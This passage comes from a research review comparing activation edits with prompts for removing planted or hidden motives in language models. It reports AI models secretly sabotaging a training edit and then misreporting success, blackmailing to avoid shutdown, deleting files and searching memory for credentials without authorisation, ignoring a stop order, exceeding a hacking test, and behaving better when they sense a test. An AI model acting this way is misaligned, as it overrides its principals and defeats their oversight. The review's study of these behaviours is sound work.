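To find a race direction, researchers change the name Greg to Jamal in a prompt and compare the activations. The closest equivalent for a motive is to compare the model with a copy that lacks it, but such a copy rarely exists. Researchers can also compare prompts where the motive affects the model's behavior with prompts where it doesn't, but they have to know which prompts those are, and the motive may affect behavior only in rare situations. For example, one model described below gives nothing but praise, but only to people who work for one company.

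It is also unclear where an edit should move the activations. The midpoint between men's and women's averages is a reasonable target in hiring, but a model moved to the midpoint between promoting a product and not promoting it would still promote it half as much. With a trait such as deference to the user, people disagree about how much is right.

Researchers study these problems by planting a motive, which means training a hidden aim into a model so that they can score their methods against a known answer. They often call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

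One can also argue that motives are no harder to edit than attributes, because a motive stored in the weights can affect the output only through activations, and a simple direction may carry it there. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* examined models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The researchers took the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered it once with yes and once with no, and built a probe from the difference in activations, without using any examples of the harmful behaviour. Such probes could identify which prompts would set off that behaviour across several base models, triggers and training methods. The researchers left open whether the probes would also work on a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception.

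A direction that seems to represent a motive may instead represent a way of speaking. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference in activations as a deception direction. They tested it on denials of knowledge, where a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence. In Llama-3.3-70B, one such direction flagged 88 per cent of false denials as deceptive, but also 95 per cent of true ones. When the wording was identical, none of their three main directions separated lies from honest answers better than the best random directions.

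Adding a deception direction still made Llama disclose less. In 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact, its average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Al Zami and colleagues think the direction may have worked through the deceptive characters' style of speech. If so, an edit can change how honest a model's answers are without acting on whatever makes it lie.

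### Suppressing three planted objectives

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) reports the most complete suppression of a planted motive. Wu and Che made three versions each of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different objective: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending the ancient theory that planets move in small circles called epicycles, or advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god. All six models pursued their objectives on every test prompt and never on a matched set of harmless prompts.

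To find an objective inside a model, Wu and Che first removed what the model had in common with others. They trained one dictionary of features on four other models, then fitted a linear map that predicts the new model's activations from those features. The part it fails to predict is the residual:

r = h − Dz

Here h is the new model's activation, z is the list of dictionary features for the same text, and D is the fitted map. Habits that most chat models share, such as common assistant phrases, are mostly in Dz, while unusual ones, such as enthusiasm for one brand of mousse, stay in the residual r. Wu and Che then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residuals from a few hundred transcripts and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the model was pursuing its objective. The planted objective ranked first in every run. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it ranked 12th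 on average in the Mistral models.

The edit subtracts a weighted combination of the top six feature directions from the activation at each token the model generates. The share of answers that expressed the objective, averaged over the six models, fell from 100 per cent to 58.8 per cent at strength 14, 5 per cent at strength 15, and zero at strength 16.

Editing only the prompt's tokens had no effect, even at a strength of 64. Such an edit can block demographic information from an applicant's name because that information enters through the prompt, but the weights can produce a planted objective again at each new token.

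Wu and Che found the features from full transcripts, including the answers in which the models promoted their objectives, and the text that most activated one feature included "Consider Lunaria Mousse". The directions may therefore represent talking about the mousse more than any inclination to promote it. This would also explain the result, since editing the prompt would do nothing before the brand had come up, and editing the answer would work by making the brand hard to mention.

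It is also unclear how useful the model's answers were after the edit. The harmless prompts never elicited the objective, before or after the edit. This shows that the edit didn't spread the objective, but not that the model still answered well. Wu and Che acknowledge that edits like theirs can make answers generic, and they present the edit as a diagnostic tool, not a finished remedy.

The objectives were also easy to target because they were narrow, harmless and active on every test prompt, and the researchers already had transcripts that showed them. The experiment did not compare the edit with an instruction. Telling the model not to recommend any brand might have worked equally well, so the result shows that an edit can suppress a planted objective, but not that it does so better than an instruction.

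### Making dishonest models honest

Direct comparisons of the two methods exist for honesty. Neither method requires identifying a particular hidden motive in this case, because one can tell any model to be honest or steer it along an honesty direction.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared such methods in five settings where models say things they believe to be false, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Fine-tuning models to reply honestly to prompts that encouraged deception worked best, though the training examples were unrelated to the five settings. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that this raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent, and that adding certain prompts raised it to 65. Steering along an honesty direction did worse than the simple prompting and fine-tuning methods.

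*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking for models that experimenters had not made dishonest. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have learned the facts. The researchers asked two of these models 90 questions on 12 censored topics, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which is uncensored and supplied the reference facts, scored 94.

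| Remedy | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Steering towards honesty | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Erasing the refusal direction | 55.2 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning on honest replies | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Plain-text completion | 62.9 | 34.8 |

Steering beat the instruction by about 7 points in the larger model and 6 in the smaller one. The comparison was fairer than most, because the researchers used the same ten practice questions to choose the best of five instructions and to set the layer and strength of the steering. The instruction chosen for the larger model began "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information." Steering still had an advantage, because it also used 306 pairs of training examples.

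For each model, another method worked better than either of these. Showing the larger model 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions raised its score by 23 points, while fine-tuning did the same for the smaller one. In plain-text completion, the model continues a document in which a censored AI has just given an evasive answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to speak. This beat steering in both models and needed no access to their internals. Prompts can therefore do much more than an instruction to be honest, so showing that an edit beats such an instruction doesn't show that it beats prompting in general.

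Some of these remedies may work without making the model more inclined to be honest. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat also raised the honesty scores noticeably, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of everyday requests. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the most successful techniques work partly by impairing a model's ability to hide information. The random directions that reduced cognitive biases may have worked similarly.

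Erasing the refusal direction comes closest to removing a trained tendency outright. The direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The researchers used published versions of the models that had the direction deleted from their weights and were then lightly fine-tuned to repair the damage. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45 to 58 per cent. The edit removed one way of withholding the truth and the model used another more often, which counting only refusals would have missed.

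The best prompts also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 15.3 at baseline, 82.6 with plain-text completion, and 76.9 when shown truthful answers. The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning on models of this size. No method eliminated false answers from any model.

### Steering across many layers

Steering does better in some experiments on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes is inaccurate but honest, so MASK compares the model's answer in a neutral setting, which is taken as its belief, with its answer under pressure to say otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models are more accurate but not more honest.

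Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, found that the result depends heavily on which layers the edit changes. They computed an honesty direction for each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest examples. They then added these directions with a strength that is greatest at one layer and falls away on either side:

strength at layer ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

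μ is the layer with the strongest edit and σ sets how widely the edit spreads. A layer at a distance of σ from the centre gets 61 per cent of the maximum strength, and one at twice that distance gets 14 per cent.

This raised the honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.8 to 38.0. In two Qwen models, steering at a single layer made honesty worse, while spreading the edit improved it. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 27.0 to 24.4 with the single-layer edit and rose to 33.9 with the spread edit. In Mistral-7B, however, the single-layer edit worked better, raising the score from 18.9 to 40.7, compared with 32.9 for the spread edit. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the spread edit also did better than fine-tuning the model towards the same honesty directions.

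These scores are somewhat inflated because Góral and colleagues tuned the settings on a quarter of the benchmark and then reported results for all of it. They also did not test an instruction. Even at the best of these scores, most answers were dishonest. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* reports a larger effect from a single honesty direction, which raised the honesty rate on MASK from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. The same direction raised honesty from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent in a model that had begun to misbehave broadly after narrow training.

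These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that steering did worse than simpler methods. The experiments used different models, tests and versions of steering, and in Góral and colleagues' experiment, changing only the layer turned a gain into a loss. So a poor result from one version of honesty steering is weak evidence against the others.

### Finding a motive before removing it

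A general push towards honesty may not stop a model from favouring a product or a country. Removing a specific motive requires knowing what it is, and in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to find out. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour once by training on conversations that demonstrated it and once by training on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

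Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5 per cent of investigations succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had another model write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did less well than the best prompting tools.

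The training method strongly affected how often investigations succeeded. Averaged over all tools, they succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku as the investigator, which was a small model even at the time, so a stronger investigator might find more.

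One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered it, because it appeared only when the user mentioned working at Anthropic. In the successful investigations, the investigator had the model write the user's next message. The model wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to try the same claim. With this technique, 15 of 16 investigations succeeded on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

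Steering the suspect model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. Yet *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* reports that its own honesty direction raised discovery on AuditBench from 40 to 85 per cent. The difference may come from the direction, how the researchers applied it or the models they chose. It will remain unclear whether an honesty edit helps to expose a hidden motive until someone runs both versions under the same conditions.

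When these investigations succeed, they produce a description in words, such as "praises Anthropic researchers". Anyone can put that description straight into an instruction, but the instruction works only if the model follows it, and the model has learned to hide the behaviour. To edit the model instead, a researcher must first find a direction in its internal representations that matches the description.

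### Edits made during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates this, starting from a written description of a trait, such as flattery. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two resulting groups of replies. The researchers choose the layer where steering with this vector has the strongest effect.

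Subtracting a persona vector while the model runs suppresses the corresponding trait. Adding the vector during training can prevent the model from learning the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model does not need to move in that direction to fit the training data.

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations that contain a lot of flattery. Without any edit, training would move the model's average activation along the flattery direction from 2 to 5. If the developers add a vector that raises the activation by 3 throughout training, it is already at 5, so the weights need little change to match the flattery in the data. When the developers stop adding the vector, the activation returns to about 2.

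*Persona Vectors* tested adding and subtracting a vector for each of three traits (malice, flattery and inventing facts) in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but could also lower MMLU scores. Adding it during training limited the trait and preserved general ability better.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning. The method finds directions that represent unwanted concepts and projects them out of the model's activations throughout training, so the model has to fit the data without using those concepts. The main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers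 about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was learning.

Unlike instructions and ordinary edits, training-time edits don't require anything to stay in place after training, so a user can't argue the model out of them and an operator can't forget to switch them on. But only developers can use them, and only against traits they anticipate before training starts. They don't remove a motive the model already has. A model trained with a direction blocked might also learn to represent the concept in another way, which *LEACE* warns can happen with scrubbing during training.

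### How far planted motives resemble unplanned ones

Planted motives usually come from a short, narrow round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A motive that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse, and removing six directions would then suppress much less of it than in the mousse experiment.

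Narrow training can also damage the model in ways that affect the test. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had learned to answer with a single yes or no, and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its answer. An auditor would have more trouble discovering its rule, but only because the training had damaged its ability to explain anything. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a method that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. The retrained models kept more of their general ability, and where that ability recovered most, a tool that reads words from activations also became better at revealing the rule.

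Greater realism does not make a motive consistently easier or harder to find. Wang and colleagues also planted demographic biases in different versions of a medical model. Gender bias was harder to find in versions that were better at general conversation, while racial bias was easier to find in versions that were better at medicine.

It is often unclear whether a model trained to lie is really lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that lie detectors need to be tested on models that believe the opposite of what they say, and that many trained models don't meet this requirement. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. The accompanying post, which has the same title, reports that the researchers surveyed seven families of trained models and found only limited evidence of a hidden belief in most of them. Honesty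 edits that steer a model to say what it believes won't correct a false statement that the model believes or makes by reflex.

Methods that work on one kind of planted dishonesty may also fail on another. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open-source models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely did better than models asked to judge the statement.

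The censored Chinese models are more realistic, because their developers trained them for real use rather than for an experiment. Wu and Che studied a similar case, the original Qwen2.5-7B without any planted objective. They selected political questions that it always declined to answer, and social questions that it always answered in terms of law and order. At its strongest, their edit reduced refusals from 100 to 64 per cent and the law-and-order framing from 100 to 42 per cent. The edit did not affect answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather.

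The same method had suppressed the planted objectives completely, so this is some evidence that planted motives are easier to remove. But it is only one case, and political framing is a broader behaviour than promoting a dessert. The method also looks only for what a model does not share with four reference models, so it would miss a motive that ordinary training had given to all of them. Tests on planted objectives do not expose this limitation. Developers also chose to teach the censorship, so none of these experiments removes a motive that nobody intended, though audits of frontier models have looked for some.

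Wang and colleagues' medical models could connect this research to the experiments on hiring. One model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third gives Asian patients lower doses. The patient's gender, age or race is in the prompt, as in the hiring experiments, but the tendency to act on it is in the model's weights. Moving activations to the midpoint between those for men and those for women might therefore stop the first bias even if nobody had discovered it. The researchers know which biases they planted and have matching questions without the trigger, so they could measure how much of each bias an instruction or an edit removes. So far, they have used these models only to test whether auditors can find the biases.

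## Evidence from audits of frontier models

Developers also look for harmful tendencies in their most capable models, where no one has planted a motive or knows the right answer in advance. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments in which the company changed the model's internal representations and recorded what it did next. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

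### Emotion directions and destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps that users had not authorised. While working on code, they deleted files without being asked, overwrote another developer's work, or altered a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

Anthropic collected transcripts of its staff's sessions in which the model took a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue. It then repeated this while steering the model along various directions. The emotion directions came from the model's activations on stories about characters who felt a given emotion. Other directions came from prompting models to act with different personalities.

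Adding a direction for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more frequent. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made them less frequent.

Steering the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more likely. Anthropic's explanation is that steering changes how often the model writes out its reasoning before its next step, and the model was less likely to do something destructive when it reasoned first. Positive emotions made it skip the reasoning more often, while negative emotions and careful personalities made it reason more often. The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotions were more active, and negative emotions and careful personalities less active, just before a destructive step than before a harmless pause to think in a similar transcript.

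The card reports the sizes of these effects only in charts, which plot the difference between adding a direction and subtracting it. This difference can be much larger than the effect of either edit alone. For example, if the unedited model acted destructively 20 per cent of the time, adding a direction might raise this to 25 per cent and subtracting it might lower it to 10 per cent. The chart would show a difference of 15 points, although adding the direction changed the rate by only 5. The experiment is so better evidence of whether each direction increases or decreases a behaviour than of how much an edit would help a developer. It compared the directions only with each other, not with a written instruction such as "ask before deleting anything".

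Another experiment shows why the effect of removing a representation can be hard to predict. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task, so it searched the computer for them, including the memory of a running program. A sparse autoencoder feature Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model didn't consider the search and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they strongly amplified it, the search also became rarer, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature produced more misbehaviour and a larger one produced refusals.

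Anthropic concludes that these features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. Deleting one would then remove both the model's inclination to take the action and its recognition that the action is bad. This worked well in the credentials case because the idea of searching had come from the model. If a user had proposed the search, the idea would still be in the prompt, but the model might no longer recognize that the search was bad.

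An edit may also need retesting whenever the model changes. Anthropic found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. It ran the steering experiments on earlier versions of the model in which destructive actions were more common. In some cases, a simple text search found the training examples that had rewarded an aggressive behaviour. A developer who can find such examples can correct them, and may then need neither an edit nor an instruction.

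### Whether the directions represent emotions

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion directions may track the situation a model is in more than any emotion. For example, a character with no options left is desperate in most stories, so a direction derived from stories about desperation will also capture having no options left. That situation, rather than desperation itself, may be what changes the model's behaviour.

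Much of the argument concerns a separate part of the card, about tasks that the model kept failing. A desperation direction became more active as the failures continued and less active once the model found a way out, even by cheating. In one task, the model had to find a proof that could not exist. The desperation direction became more active during the honest attempts and less active when the model settled on a trivial trick. Directions for hope and satisfaction then became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer strange for an emotion but natural for a representation of finished work. However, people who wrongly believe they have solved a problem are also satisfied, so this example gives little reason to prefer one interpretation over the other.

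The emotion paranoia and the personality trait perfectionism both made the model more careful. Peiris takes this as a sign that both put the model into a risk-aware context, but Anthropic's account, in which both make the model stop and think, explains the result equally well.

Anthropic's earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support Peiris better. Adding the desperation direction made the model cheat more, but its writing stayed composed. Subtracting the calm direction also made it cheat more, but it then wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and announced that it would cheat. This difference suggests that the directions affect conduct and tone at least partly separately.

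Removing calm made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, while adding peacefulness made Mythos Preview more destructive. A developer who makes a model calmer to stop it from cheating might therefore also make it delete more files. This is only a possibility, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes Anthropic has already documented. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a task after the user had told it not to read the records containing that answer. It submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported that features related to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at that point, but reported no emotion readings. If the emotion directions were inactive, a monitor that tracked only desperation would miss this kind of concealment.

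The card reports one measurement of the overlap between the two kinds of representation. The emotions closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Projecting out any one of these emotions would weaken the feature by less than 2 per cent.

A mislabelled direction can pass a steering test and still be the wrong one to erase. In a hypothetical example, a direction for "no legitimate options left" causes cheating and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the desperation direction. Adding 10 units of desperation moves the model 6 units along the causal direction, so it cheats more and the desperation label looks correct. But if an activation is already 10 units along the causal direction, erasing desperation lowers it only to 10 × (1 − 0.6²) =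 6.4, which leaves almost two thirds of the cause in place.

The same error could occur in hiring if a direction labelled "race" mostly captured informal speech. Karvonen and Marks partly guarded against this by testing their race direction on cues they had not used to find it, such as college affiliations. An instruction can also name the wrong cause, but it doesn't have to name one. "Do not cheat" applies whether the model cheats out of something like desperation or because it has run out of options.

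### Factors that hold other factors in check

Some system cards also report how models behaved when Anthropic suppressed their internal representations of being tested. In Mythos Preview, as in earlier models, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

The model's belief that it was being tested had apparently suppressed a willingness to help with misuse. Being tested should not affect how a model behaves, so this belief is an unwanted decision factor, but removing it made the model behave worse. More generally, removing one factor can expose another that it was suppressing.

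This could happen in hiring as well. Suppose a model takes 3 points off an applicant's score for a career gap but gives 2 back if the applicant is a woman, perhaps because many women interrupt their careers to raise children. An employer edits the model to represent every applicant as midway between male and female, so everyone with a gap now gets 1 point back. A paired audit finds no difference between men and women. But women with career gaps now lose 2 points instead of 1, so some of them will fall below the cut-off, and the penalty may have been unfair to begin with.

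It is hard to know in advance whether a factor causes or prevents harm. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game. Removing the belief that a scenario is artificial could therefore make one model behave worse and another better.

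A small outside paired audit suggests that this factor has become stronger in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. It affected Fable 5.2 much as a prohibition might, although it did not forbid anything. The result comes from one sentence in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

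In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to their system card, Anthropic's automated judge concluded in 43 per cent of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

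The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of the test caused the improvement. If awareness caused it, the models still have the tendency and could act on it whenever they believe that nobody is testing them.

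### Orders and prohibitions in simulated jobs

The evidence on instructions comes from simulations in which a model works as an agent at a fictional company, with access to files and messages. In the best-known tests of 2025, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Explicitly prohibiting such harmful actions made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

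*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, an AI company is using concept ablation fine-tuning, the training-time edit described earlier, to remove a model's representations of introspection. The agent running the project has objected that the model would lose the ability to withdraw its consent. The project leader has told the agent that the decision is final and restricted the agent's right to post messages about it.

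Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run, it replaced the concept directions with zeros, so the training finished normally but removed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved directions. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Open disobedience was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

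These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Eleven secret interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent, and none in 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 16 per cent. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models. Every run included the leader's decision, so the experiment does not measure how much worse the models would have behaved without it.

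The sabotage illustrates a practical weakness of edits. People can read an instruction in a prompt, but a file of concept directions is just numbers, and the zeros had the right format. The team could have noticed the problem from the probe readings, which hardly changed during training. A developer who relies on an edit has to check that the finished model has changed, especially if AI agents carry out the work.

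A second scenario includes a clearer order to stop. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, it discovered the fraud and passed details to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away. In another run, it followed his requests to send the investors a misleading notice and delete the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to falsify board meeting minutes.

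A more obedient model would have followed its instructions in the first run but would still have caused the harm in the second. A company that relies on instructions needs an obedient model, but an obedient model will also follow harmful instructions unless something else stops it. Editing the model's representations might help, but Lynch and colleagues did not try it, and the steering experiments on Mythos Preview did not include a written prohibition.

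### Who can check these results

Anthropic had no planted motive to check against, so it had to infer Mythos Preview's motives from features it had labelled itself and from a tool that translates activations into sentences. Because the tool can invent details, Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur across many tokens. As with probes, even a consistent reading does not show that a concept caused the action. In two cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a hidden grader, Anthropic did not test whether those thoughts affected the model's actions.

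Anthropic used steering in all these experiments to diagnose behaviour, not as a permanent safeguard in a deployed model. A diagnostic edit can be useful even if it makes the model perform worse, because it only has to reveal what influences a decision. An edit in a deployed model would have to preserve the model's other behaviour over millions of conversations, which the experiments on destructive actions did not test.

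Outsiders without white-box access can check little of this, though Anthropic's wider safety argument does receive some outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of that report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. They worked from the report alone, so they could judge its reasoning but not rerun the experiments behind it.
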